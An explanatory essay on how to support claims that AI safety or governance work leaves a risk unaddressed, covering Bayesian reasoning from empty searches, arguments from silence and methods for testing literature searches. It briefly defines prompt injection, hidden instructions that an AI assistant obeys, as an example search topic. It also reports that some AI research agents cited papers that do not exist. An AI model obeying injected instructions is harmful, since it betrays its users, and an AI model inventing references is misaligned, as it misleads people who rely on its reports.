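# How to justify claims of gaps in AI safety and governance coverage

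## What a gap claim says and when an empty search supports it

A gap claim states that nothing in a named body of work, as of a named date, addresses a given risk to a given standard. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often make such claims. A researcher writes that no earlier study has looked at a way AI systems might do harm, or an adviser tells a minister that no law applies to that harm. Most of the examples come from AI safety, the technical study of how to keep AI systems from causing damage, and AI governance, which deals with the laws, standards and company policies that constrain the people who build and use them.

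Funders and legislators act on gap claims, but these claims are hard to support. One document can prove that somebody has dealt with a risk, but the claim that nobody has must be inferred from a search that found nothing. The strength of that inference depends on what the search covered and how much of the relevant work it would have found.

### Corpus, date, risk and standard

In 2026 an analyst compared 21 AI governance instruments with a list of 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The analyst concluded that no existing instrument deals coherently with AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little supervision, for example by booking flights, writing code, managing money or running infrastructure.

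A reader could not easily check this conclusion. "No existing instrument" covers every law and policy in the world, but the corpus, the set of documents the analyst examined, held only 21. The analyst chose them for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI. That selection is unlikely to include payment law, which determines who bears the loss when a transfer goes wrong and so matters for an agent that manages money. The conclusion also has no date, although the analyst expected instruments to change and promised to update the comparison.

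The risk is vague too, because "agents" names a type of system without specifying the harm. An agent might lose its owner's savings, break into a computer or resist being switched off, and a different set of documents would count as coverage in each case. The analyst also says that agents did not fit any of the 29 risks on the list, so no row of scores supports the conclusion about them.

The remaining issue is the standard of coverage, meaning the extent to which a document or corpus addresses a risk. The analyst scored an instrument 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it only acknowledged the risk in a preamble or a statement of principles, 2 if it contained specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed those provisions. The analyst noted that even a 3 reflects intent and does not guarantee that the policy works. Effect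 is a further degree, and showing it requires evidence that the provision has reduced harm. "Coherently" does not correspond to any of these degrees, so if someone produced a rule about agents, a defender of the claim could reply that the rule was not coherent, and nothing would count as a refutation.

A testable version might be that, on 1 April 2026, none of these 21 instruments contained a specific requirement aimed at financial loss caused by AI systems that act without human approval of each step. This claim is much narrower and less striking, but a critic would know which documents to check and could find it false.

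### Research, reviews, rules and enforcement

People use "gap" for several different shortages. A gap in research means that nobody has done the studies. A gap in reviews means that studies exist but nobody has collected and weighed them. A gap in rules means that no law, standard or company policy requires anyone to address a risk. A gap in enforcement means that a requirement exists but nobody inspects, fines or otherwise holds anyone to it.

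One of these shortages can exist without the others. There may be thirty experiments on a risk across six disciplines but no survey of them, so a newcomer who reads only surveys will think nobody has studied it. A legislature can ban a practice that nobody has studied. The company safety policies in the 2026 comparison earned its highest scores on technical safety but no 3 on any risk, because the companies wrote detailed provisions that no outside body could enforce. Reporting "a gap" there without saying which kind would mislead some readers.

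The evidence also differs by type of gap. A search of research databases can help show whether studies exist, but it provides almost no evidence about whether rules exist. A lawyer can learn what the rules are by reading the statutes, but will learn very little about whether regulators apply them.

The claim that a gap matters is separate from the claim that it exists, and writers tend to move from one to the other without noticing. The same analyst described the emptiest parts of the comparison, including economic and social risks, as the places where new governance would bring the highest return. The scores cannot support that, because a zero does not show how likely or large the harm is, whether a law not written for AI already covers it, or whether a new rule would reduce it. Most conceivable subjects have no literature or regulation, usually because nobody needs any. An argument that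 a gap matters therefore needs separate premises about the size of the risk and what filling the gap would achieve. A heavily studied risk may still be the one that most needs more research.

### False gaps and false coverage

A gap claim can be wrong in two ways. A false gap is a risk reported as unaddressed when something does address it, and false coverage is a risk reported as addressed when nothing substantively addresses it.

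Whether a report is a false gap or false coverage depends on the standard for counting a risk as addressed. A framework might list loss of human control over AI as a concern in its preamble but require nothing on the subject in its articles. Calling the risk "unaddressed" is a false gap if the standard is a mention, while calling it "addressed" is false coverage if the standard is a provision. Two readers who don't state their standards can therefore disagree about the gap and both be right.

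A false claim of a gap leads researchers to repeat existing work and legislators to write redundant rules, while a false claim of coverage leads everyone to neglect the risk. Someone who worries more about complacency than about duplication may reasonably choose a method that tends to undercount coverage. The 2026 analyst did so openly, giving statements of aspiration a score of 1 at most. A low score on such a scale is weaker evidence of a gap than the same score on a neutral one.

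A careless reader can report a gap that doesn't exist or coverage that doesn't exist, but an empty search can lead only to a false gap, which happens whenever the relevant document exists and the search missed it.

### How finding nothing can be evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If the slogan were right, no search could support a gap claim.

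The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" using a principle about likelihoods. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose a search is more likely to find a document if a risk has coverage than if it has none. Then the search is more likely to come up empty if the risk has no coverage, because the probabilities of finding and not finding a document add up to one under each hypothesis. So an empty search is always some evidence of a gap, provided that a successful one would have been evidence of coverage. But that evidence can be very weak, and to that extent the slogan is right.

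Sober's own example was the fossil record. If two living species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, creatures intermediate between them once existed, and a fossil of one would favour common ancestry. Finding no such fossil slightly favours separate ancestry. In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) assumes a 0.1 chance of finding an intermediate fossil if one exists, and a 0.1 chance that a misleading one exists even under separate ancestry. The probability of finding nothing is then 0.9 if the ancestry is common and 0.99 if it is separate. The ratio is 1.1, so finding nothing should barely change anyone's view.

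Archaeologists are in a better position, because people who live in one place for a generation leave many potsherds and worked stones, most of which last, and excavators go through the soil square by square. With a detection chance of 0.8 instead of 0.1, the ratio rises to about 5. One of Wallach's cases is Et-Tell, a mound in Palestine that scholars generally identified with the biblical city of Ai. Judith Marquet-Krause dug there in the 1930s and found no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many of her contemporaries accepted that the conquest described in the book of Joshua had not happened. A larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her result. Wallach observes that in such cases the burden shifts to the doubter, who must identify a specific process that could have removed every trace.

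For a literature search, the counterpart of the detection chance is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. (People estimate it by testing the search on documents they already know to be relevant.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of a gap after a search with no hits:

P(gap | no hit) = P(gap) × P(no hit | gap) ÷ [P(gap) × P(no hit | gap) + P(coverage) × P(no hit | coverage)]

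With even prior odds, P(gap) and P(coverage) are both 0.5. If nothing addresses the risk, the search is certain to find nothing, so P(no hit | gap) is 1. If exactly one paper addresses it and recall is 0.8, the search misses that paper with probability 0.2. The probability of a gap after an empty search is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.83.

Suppose that coverage, if there is any, would consist of three papers, and that the search catches or misses each one independently. The chance of missing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, and the probability of a gap rises to 0.99. With recall of 0.3 and a single paper, it rises only from 0.5 to 0.59. The table gives the same calculation for other values, and its last column starts from a 0.2 probability that the gap is real.

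| Recall of the search | One paper, even odds | Three papers missed independently, even odds | One paper, prior probability of a gap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | 0.83 |

The last column applies to busy subjects. If thousands of people work on AI safety and the risk is an obvious one, a researcher should start out doubting that everyone overlooked it, and a decent search that finds nothing will only bring them to roughly even odds that the gap is real.

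An empty search is good evidence against a sizeable literature but much poorer evidence against one obscure article. We don't know beforehand how many papers a covered topic would have, so suppose one and three are equally likely. With recall of 0.8 and even prior odds of a gap, an empty search raises the probability of a gap to 0.91, and about 96 per cent of the remaining doubt is that a single paper exists. The same search can therefore justify "there is no established body of work on this" without justifying "no one has studied this".

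### When the misses are not independent

The figure of 0.99 assumed that the search misses each paper independently. That is usually wrong, because people who work on the same problem read one another and pick up the same words, and a search matches words. If all three papers come from economists who use a name for the risk that an AI researcher would never type, the search will miss all three for the same reason.

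In the extreme case, a search strategy has an average recall of 0.8 because it finds every relevant paper on four subjects in five and none on the fifth, where it lacks the right search terms. The chance of missing every paper on any one subject is then 0.2, whether there are three papers or three hundred, so the probability of a gap after an empty search stays at 0.83.

Even a small chance that a search lacks the right vocabulary limits how strongly an empty result supports a gap claim. If that chance is 0.1, the search is otherwise flawless, and a gap was as likely as not beforehand, an empty result can raise the probability of a gap to at most 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. This limit holds however many papers there would be to find if the gap weren't real. Running the same query in more databases does not help, because it would still lack the right vocabulary. It is better to add a search that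 could fail for a different reason, such as following the citations of a related paper or asking an economist.

Wallach's general formula includes two more factors that can weaken the inference. The ratio is (1 − αq) ÷ (1 − αp), where α is the chance of detecting a trace if there is one, p is the chance that a trace exists if the hypothesis of presence is true, and q is the chance that a misleading trace exists if it is false. The calculations above set p to 1, on the assumption that anyone who had addressed the risk would have left a document in the corpus. That is often untrue of AI, because a company may have tested its models for a danger and published nothing. If such work has only an even chance of leaving a public document, a search with recall of 0.8 and no misleading hits gives a ratio of 1.67, which raises the probability of a gap from 0.5 to 0.625. Even a perfect search would raise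 it only to 0.67 while p stays at 0.5.

Because a stray object can mislead, archaeologists often treat very few finds as none. One camel bone in an older layer did not persuade the excavators of the Araba valley that people kept camels there earlier than previously thought. Writers who claim that there is "virtually no work" on a risk do something similar with a handful of papers. Sometimes they are right to, when the papers mention the risk only in passing. But Wallach points out that requiring more finds before accepting that something was there makes a positive verdict stronger and a negative one less secure. Someone who will not call a risk "addressed" until ten papers exist will routinely report false gaps.

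An empty search is also direct evidence only about the places searched. For many years archaeologists dated the arrival of people in the Americas to about 13,500 years ago because so many excavated sites held nothing older. Finds elsewhere have since put that date in serious doubt. Each empty site was good evidence about that site, but extending the result to two continents was a separate inference with its own weaknesses. The analyst who generalized from 21 instruments to "no existing instrument" made the same kind of inference.

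According to Wallach, the philosopher Michael Strevens holds that absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence, because the likelihoods depend on background assumptions that competent people estimate differently. For example, two AI researchers who estimate a search's recall at 0.3 and 0.9 will draw very different conclusions when it finds nothing, and both may have decent reasons for their estimates. The objection has much less force once someone has measured recall instead of guessing it.

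### "I would have heard about it by now"

Many gap claims rest on no search at all. An expert who has followed a field for years says that nobody is working on a problem, and the unspoken reason is that such work would have reached the expert's ears. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this inference closely, and its formula is the title of one of his essays, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He calls a belief that rests on it coverage-supported. (His "coverage" is the reporting of news, a narrower thing than the coverage of a risk by a document.)

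Concluding that something hasn't happened because no one has reported it can be good reasoning. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a paper in the journal *Episteme*, gives the example of an office worker in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and rightly dismisses the rumour because the newspapers have not reported it. The paper lists five conditions that Goldberg sets for such a belief to amount to knowledge. There must be a source that tends to report on matters of that kind, it must uncover and publicise them reliably, and it must have had enough time to do so. The person must also have come across no report, and must be someone who would have come across one if it existed.

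An expert on AI safety who says "I would know" is asserting all five conditions about a particular area of research. Reliable coverage is often the weak one. The expert may rely on a few conferences, some newsletters and a circle of colleagues, which together pick up nearly everything that AI laboratories publish on deception by language models but very little of what insurance lawyers write about liability for software. Time is another weak point in such a fast-moving field, because a result has to be written up, posted and noticed before an expert's silence about it is evidence that it doesn't exist. The silence condition is trivially met, because the expert has heard of no such work, and it is the only one of the five that the expert can confirm by introspection.

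In the *Episteme* paper's second case, the inference fails. A white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s hears that the police habitually stop Black drivers without cause. He rejects the story because he thinks his newspaper would have printed it if it were true. The story is true, and according to the paper, racial injustice made the newspaper an unreliable source on that subject. He reasons in the same way as the woman in Manhattan, but their sources differ in what they would have reported.

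Goldberg, in the newspaper column *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard. But the fall had attracted little attention in the news, so the fact that he hadn't heard about it was almost no evidence against it.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, adapts this inference to defend ordinary people's trust in experts. He argues that a layperson need not see scientists rebut every objection, as long as a good objection would have received an answer and any resulting change in expert opinion would have become widely known. But he says the principle does not work for fine details or matters of little public interest. If a video dates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to 2500 BCE, centuries before the accepted date, a viewer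 cannot dismiss it on the ground that a revision would have made the news, because it might well not have. Most gap claims about AI concern subjects more like this one than like major news events. Specialists hear more than laypeople do, but even they would not hear about some developments.

Levy also points out that whether a belief has this kind of support depends on how reliable the sources actually are, and the believer may be wrong about that without noticing. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a sense of the field, because an expert whose sources would not have reported the news may feel just as sure as one whose sources would have.

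### Arguments from silence

Historians have argued about the same inference for much longer, under the name of the argument from silence: a chronicler does not mention an event, so the event did not happen. The philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the argument into parts, and Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out his scheme and applies it. Given that the event took place, how probable is it that the author would have noticed it? If he noticed, how probable is it that he would have recorded it? And if he recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians today know of it? Multiplying the three answers gives a rough figure for how strongly one should have expected to find a mention. (Strictly it is a minimum, because word of the event might have come down by some other route.)

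If each answer has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each has a probability of 0.67, the product is 0.3, and silence raises that probability only to 0.59, so the argument has little force. An empty literature search with recall of 0.3 gives the same result by the same arithmetic. Silence becomes decisive as the expected chance of a mention approaches one, but McGrew thinks, in Wallach's summary, that historical texts seldom come anywhere near that.

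When the Greek historian Thucydides doesn't mention violent conflict within a city, historians have taken this as a sign that none occurred. *The Silence of Thucydides*, a study of how he describes such conflicts, similarly concludes that his silence is much weaker evidence than they commonly assume.

Milstead's main case adds a layer that is very common in gap claims. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that the later church historian Eusebius, who quotes many writings now lost, does not report Papias as mentioning them. J. B. Lightfoot, who answered Cassels, saw that this argument inferred Papias's silence from Eusebius's silence. For a mention to reach us, Papias had to notice the Gospels and write about them, and his text had to survive until Eusebius read it. Eusebius then had to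 notice the passage and record it in a work that survives today. Milstead therefore multiplies the probabilities of these six steps. If each is 0.95, the argument is about as strong as McGrew's with three terms of 0.9. If each is 0.6, Eusebius's silence barely raises the probability of the conclusion.

A reader is in Cassels's position if they find no mention of a danger in the recent surveys of AI risk and conclude that no research on it exists. For a survey to mention such research, researchers would have had to do the work and publish it where the survey's author would look, and the author would have had to find it, judge it relevant and have room for it. If there are six such steps, each with a generous 0.9 probability, finding no mention in the surveys raises the probability of a research gap from 0.5 to 0.68. The reader has quite good evidence of a gap in the surveys but rather weak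 evidence of a gap in research.

Silence may also be deliberate. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, which models how people interpret a failure to deny something unflattering, attributes much silence to a conflict between what a source wants its audience to believe and outside constraints on what it can say. This matters particularly for company documents. A firm that leaves a danger out of its public safety policy may have done nothing about it, but it may also have followed its lawyers' advice or avoided describing an attack that others could copy. In McGrew's terms, the chance of recording is low for reasons unrelated to whether the firm noticed the danger, so the omission is weak evidence about what the firm does. It is still excellent evidence about what the firm has publicly committed to, which may be enough for a claim about rules.

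Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that the probabilistic account, which relies on how much evidence was expected, makes no sense of the sciences of the deep past. Researchers there often appeal to missing evidence although they seldom had much reason to expect any. He argues that the appeal is legitimate because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions on which the main hypothesis depends. This probably doesn't justify a published claim that a risk is unaddressed, because readers of the claim want to know whether it is true. But it is sound advice for someone whose search has just found nothing. When recall is unknown, an empty search is mainly a reason to check each assumption: that the work would be public, that it would be in this database, and that it would contain the search terms.

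## How to test a literature search

An empty search is weak evidence of a gap if the search has low recall, meaning that it finds only a small share of the relevant documents. Searchers cannot calculate recall directly because they don't know how many relevant documents exist. Most methods for handling this problem come from medicine, where researchers write systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a question by a fixed, published procedure. A review that misses half the trials of a drug may recommend the wrong treatment.

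### Relative recall

Medical librarians traditionally tested a search against hand searching, in which someone reads through journals issue by issue and notes every relevant article. This is slow enough to discourage people from testing their searches. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (Sampson, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) proposed a quicker method, which is to test the search against studies that earlier reviewers had already collected by several routes. The share of those studies that the search finds is its relative recall. Other researchers had already done this with smaller collections, often without calling it relative recall.

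Sampson's team took 105 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical treatments. The reviewers had typically searched five databases and used two other techniques, most often checking reference lists and writing to experts. The reviews included 2,014 trials, of which 1,456 were in MEDLINE, the main American database of medical articles. The team tested three versions of a filter, a block of search terms that picks out randomised trials. The broadest version found 1,422 of the 1,456, a relative recall of 0.98, and the narrower ones had relative recalls of 0.94 and 0.91.

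Those scores leave out the 558 trials that MEDLINE did not contain. Including them in the denominator lowers the three scores to about 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. The scores also don't measure how well a reviewer chose search terms for the disease or the drug, because the filter covered only the type of study.

The misses were also unevenly spread. The broadest filter missed nothing in 86 of the 105 reviews, but 10 of its 34 misses came from a single review. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a filter works well for any one topic, and a gap claim usually concerns one topic.

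Sampson and colleagues also warn that relative recall can be high when true recall is close to zero, if the earlier reviewers and the new search overlooked the same documents. They guard against this by pooling many reviews, but someone testing a search on one narrow risk can't do that.

### Running the test

*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a routine that works on a database's ordinary search page. Suppose a researcher wants to find the literature on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI assistant reads and obeys them.

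The researcher assembles the benchmark set before writing any search terms. The documents should come from earlier reviews, reference lists, colleagues' recommendations and personal collections, and an expert should check them. They should not come from the databases the researcher is about to search, because documents found there with obvious terms are the ones the search will find anyway.

Next, the researcher looks up all 30 documents in a database by joining their identifiers, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles, with the operator OR. If a document doesn't appear, the researcher searches for its title, because the database may hold it with a wrong or missing code. Perhaps 24 of the 30 are there. The researcher leaves the other six out of the calculation for this database but keeps a note of them, since they point to other places worth searching.

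Then the researcher combines the real search string with the benchmark string using AND. If this returns 18 of the 24 benchmark documents, relative recall is 0.75. Searching for the benchmark string NOT the real search string lists the six missed documents. The researcher reads their titles and abstracts to learn why the search missed them. One paper may describe "adversarial instructions in tool outputs" without using the words "prompt injection". Another may use "chatbot" where the string required "language model".

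The researcher adds the missing terms and tests the search again, recording each version and its number of hits, because every broad term also brings in irrelevant records. Some misses can't reasonably be fixed, and Lagisz and colleagues advise reporting these as known limitations, along with the exact search strings and the list of benchmark documents.

If the researcher keeps adding terms until the string finds all 24 benchmark documents, that score is no longer a fair estimate of how well the string finds relevant documents outside the benchmark. The same is true if the search terms came from the benchmark documents in the first place. It is safer to revise the string using some of the documents and calculate the final score on the rest.

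A small benchmark set gives only a rough estimate of recall. A search with a true recall of only 0.74 has about a one in twenty chance of finding all ten documents in a set of ten. The equivalent recall is about 0.90 for a set of thirty and 0.22 for a set of two. There is no established best size for a set and no agreed pass mark. Developers of medical search filters have used between 15 and 1,347 documents, and Sampson's team suggests about 100.

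These calculations treat the benchmark documents as a random sample of the literature, which they never quite are. People recommend the papers they remember, which tend to be easy to find. Reference lists are biased too. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had a language model rate how relevant the references in 250 computer science papers were to the papers citing them. It rated only 51 per cent as moderately relevant or better, against 86 to 88 per cent for lists of equal length that the best automatic rankers picked. Part of the difference arises because authors also cite standard methods and software. Authors were also about two and a half times as likely as the best rankers to choose their own work or a direct co-author's. A benchmark set copied from one group's references therefore includes documents that no topical search should find, and over-represents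 work by that group and its collaborators.

Few reviewers report any such test. Lagisz's team examined 100 systematic reviews from many disciplines, all published in 2022, and found one that mentioned validating its search. In 44 of the reviews, the search terms were missing or too vague to repeat. Only one of 100 Cochrane protocols, the plans that reviewers publish before starting, mentioned a test, although 78 involved a professional searcher. Some of the other reviewers may have tested their searches without saying so, but readers can't tell which ones did.

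### Peer review of the search string

A second searcher can also check the search string for mistakes, usually with the PRESS checklist. *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* (McGowan, Sampson and colleagues, 2016) sets out the 2015 version, which has six parts. In the first three, the reviewer checks whether the string matches the research question, whether operators such as AND and OR are in the right places, and whether the string uses the database's subject headings properly. The other three cover ordinary text words and their synonyms, spelling and syntax, and limits such as language or date.

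The reviewer should check the search before anyone runs it. Most of the expert searchers McGowan's team surveyed preferred a review after the search string for the first database was ready but before the searcher had adapted it for other databases.

Audits suggest that published searches often contain errors. Sampson and McGowan (2006), in *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency*, started with 105 MEDLINE strategies from Cochrane reviews and excluded 11 duplicates and 31 that the reviewers had reported too poorly to assess. Two librarians checked the remaining 63 for eleven kinds of error and found at least one in 90.5 per cent of them. 82.5 per cent had an error that could lower recall, such as a missing subject heading or spelling variant.

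Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, checked the PubMed search strategies of 137 reviews published in January 2018. PubMed is the free public route into MEDLINE. They found errors in 92.7 per cent of the strategies, and 78.1 per cent had errors that affected recall. The most common error was missing synonyms, in 54 per cent, and about half lacked variant forms of a word, such as including "agent" but not "agents". The researchers had excluded another 216 reviews because they could not identify a specific PubMed strategy, so the 137 were the better-documented ones.

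Neither audit counted the documents that searches missed because of errors. Leaving out a synonym loses no papers if every paper that uses it also uses a word already in the search string, and Salvador-Oliván's team says it did not measure the effect on complete searches. We therefore can't infer recall from the 78 per cent error rate, but that rate does make it unwise to assume that a published search was sound.

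AI researchers probably have less protection against these errors than doctors do. MEDLINE's indexers attach standard subject headings to articles, so a search by heading can find a paper whose abstract uses an unfamiliar word. AI safety has no such shared index. The preprint server arXiv, where most AI papers appear, sorts them only into broad categories such as machine learning, so searchers depend almost entirely on guessing which words a paper uses.

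There is little evidence that peer review of searches helps. Duffy and Lefebvre (2023), who keep a running summary of the research, found no evidence on whether the PRESS checklist improves finished reviews. They cite an internal study at Canada's health technology agency in which reviewed searches found more relevant articles and better ones. A check takes under two hours, so little evidence is needed to justify it. But a PRESS reviewer who shares the searcher's vocabulary will overlook the same synonyms, and a benchmark set from a different community may reveal the missing terms.

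### Documents outside the databases

Relative recall in a database does not account for relevant documents that the database does not hold. Much of the relevant material may be grey literature, meaning reports, preprints, theses and web pages that appear outside journals and commercial publishing.

Medical reviews show the risk of searching only one database. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall et al., 2019) checked whether PubMed held the 16,088 studies included in the main analyses of 2,512 Cochrane reviews. It held 88.6 per cent of them, but for 94 of the 2,512 analyses, or about one in 27, it held none. Someone who searched only PubMed on those questions would have found no studies and could have announced a false gap. The simulation also assumed that a searcher would find everything PubMed contained, so real searches would do worse.

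Those percentages do not apply to AI. Researchers in AI safety post preprints, companies publish evaluations of their models on their own websites, and some influential arguments exist only as posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A database of journals and conference proceedings will miss much of this work, and a forum search will miss the journals. A searcher can measure how much each source misses on a given topic by looking up every benchmark document in it. If Scopus, a large commercial database, holds 12 of 30 benchmark documents, no search string can raise recall there above about 0.4.

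Testing is harder on websites because forum posts usually have no permanent identifier and many sites' search boxes do not accept long strings with AND and OR. Lagisz and colleagues suggest exporting the results and comparing the lists by hand or with a short program. For a laboratory's research page with a few hundred entries, reading all the titles may be quicker and avoids errors in the search string.

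### Estimating what two searches both missed

Without a benchmark set, capture-recapture can estimate how many documents a search missed. Ecologists devised the method to count animals such as fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one search finds 60 relevant documents, another finds 50, and 40 are in both. The first search found 40 of the 50 documents in the second, which suggests a recall of 0.8. If 60 documents are 0.8 of the total, the total is 75. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, here 60 × 50 ÷ 40. Together the searches found 70 different documents, so they missed about 5.

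The formula assumes that finding a document in one search makes it no more likely that the other will find it. Searches that share terms break this assumption. Suppose the true total is 100 and 25 of the documents use a vocabulary neither searcher thought of. Among the other 75, the first search finds 80 per cent and the second two thirds, independently. The counts are again 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate is again 75, which implies that 5 documents were missed, but the searches have missed 30. The counts would be the same if 250 documents used the unfamiliar vocabulary.

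Even without such a hidden group, shared search habits increase the overlap and so lower the estimate. With 48 documents in common, the formula would give a total of 62.5, with fewer than one missing. Searches with different specialities can raise the estimate too high. If one covers law journals and the other computer science, an overlap of 10 would give a total of 300 documents, most of which may not exist.

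With three or more searches, a statistician can add terms to a model for pairs of searches that tend to find the same documents. The estimated number of missing documents then depends on which terms the model includes. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* (Friedrich, Groll and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of hand-selected and automatically selected terms on two medical reviews. For a review on preventing blockages in bile-duct stents, the hand-selected model gave an estimate of 82 missing articles (95 per cent interval 52 to 128), and the automatic method gave 127 (86 to 186). For a review on excess iron in patients with sickle cell disease, the hand-selected model gave 140 (116 to 168) and the automatic method gave 188 (159 to 223).

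Each interval reflects the uncertainty within one model but not the uncertainty about which model is right. In the sickle cell case, the second estimate lies outside the first one's interval. A searcher who gets figures like these can safely conclude that many articles are missing, but should not present the estimated number as a measurement.

Capture-recapture works better when the methods fail for unrelated reasons. Marshall's team used it to check whether they had correctly matched studies to PubMed records. One method compared titles, authors, dates and journal names. Another used the identifier that Cochrane gives each publication listed in a review, so a misspelt title would not affect it. The team estimated that they had retrieved 98.8 per cent of the linked records. For a gap claim, a keyword search and a list compiled by an economist make a better pair than two keyword searches by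 the same person.

### When to stop reading

A broad search string returns thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. In *Modular literature review*, Koivu, Hunter and colleagues (2021) looked for treatments that reduce low birth weight. They found 61,279 records, screened 35,244 titles and abstracts, and ended with 365 eligible articles, about 1% of those screened.

Software can rank records by likely relevance, but the reader still has to decide when to stop. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, and after 2,000 the reader has found 95 relevant documents and is finding few new ones. A common shortcut is to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. But if 80 relevant documents were scattered at random among the remaining 8,000, the next 50 records would all be irrelevant about 60 per cent of the time.

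A statistical stopping rule starts with a target, such as 95 per cent confidence that the reader has found at least 95 per cent of the relevant records. Suppose the reader has found 95 relevant records and has 8,000 left to read. If six or more of those are relevant, the reader has found too few, since 95 out of 101 is 94 per cent. If six are relevant, a random sample of 3,150 would miss all of them with a probability just under 0.05. So if a sample of that size contains no relevant record, the reader may stop and leave the other 4,850 unread. If it does contain one, the reader continues.

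A stopping rule saves almost no reading for someone who wants to show that nothing exists. To detect a single relevant record among 8,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the reader must sample 95 per cent of them, or 7,600. A stopping rule therefore suits the claim that a reviewer has gathered nearly all of a literature, but it is a poor basis for claiming that there is none unless the ranking software has performed well on similar documents.

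The rule also covers only what the search returned. To estimate recall after reading, multiply the share of the literature that the sources hold, the share of those records that the search string finds, and the share of the relevant records found that the reader recognises. If these are 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, recall is 0.73. Using language models to do the reading lowers the last share. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI-assisted screening generally keeps 87.8 to 95.8 per cent of the relevant records and correctly discards 44.2 to 80.9 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

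### Searches by language models

Many people now check for a gap by asking an AI system to find the literature. AI companies' deep research products run dozens of searches, open the results and write a report with references. Several teams measured the recall of these products in 2025 and 2026 and mostly found it low.

In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven such agents to find the experiments behind a table in a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. The table drew on 19 articles. Each agent ran five times on the same prompt, which asked for up to 20 articles published before 2005. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 53.7 per cent of the 19 articles on average. Its individual runs found between 37 and 74 per cent, or 7 to 14 articles, so a user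 who ran it once might have got a very different result from one who ran it twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 38.9 per cent and Edison, a specialised literature agent, 29.5 per cent.

Two of the seven agents also invented references. Of the different articles each one cited, 27 of 60 did not exist for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and 20 of 69 did not exist for GLM-5.2. An invented paper on a neglected risk makes that risk look covered, so someone has to open every reference before counting it.

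Recall was lower still in *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can retrieve the papers that experts cite on a subject and organise them as the experts did. The best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9 per cent of the papers. In a repeat with three newer agents, the best found 25.1 per cent, and the improvement came mainly from listing more papers. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier evaluations and, according to Romanov's team, found that searches by language models missed between 68 and 96 per cent of the relevant studies.

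Following references finds many papers that keyword searches miss. Sahu and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes keyword queries for three scholarly databases, and the software then follows the references of the papers it finds, and the references of those papers in turn. The keyword queries alone found less than 20 per cent of the papers that the 250 test papers cited. Following references raised recall above 80 per cent, but only in lists of 10,000 results. A test paper had about 37 references on average, so a reader would have to pick out some 30 wanted papers from 10,000. In the first 1,000 results, the best version found 51.9 per cent. The system also started from the full text of a finished paper, which someone looking into an apparently empty subject does not have. And references lead only to work that somebody in the chain has cited, so following them will miss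 an isolated group of researchers.

Language models do better when they write the search string and a database retrieves the papers. Nasser (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, had a model break each review's question into parts, expand the terms for each part and assemble a search string, and reports an average recall of 0.9. That average comes from reviews with a known literature, and recall on a particular topic may be lower.

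| Test | What did the searching | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| *TaxoBench* | Best deep-research agent, first test | 21% |
| *TaxoBench* | Best of three newer agents | 25% |
| Romanov and colleagues | GPT-5.5, mean of five runs | 39% |
| Romanov and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, mean of five runs | 54% |
| Sahu and colleagues | Keyword queries only | under 20% |
| Sahu and colleagues | Keywords and references, first 1,000 results | 52% |
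| Sahu and colleagues | Keywords and references, first 10,000 results | over 80% |
| Nasser | Search string written by a model, run in a database | 90% |

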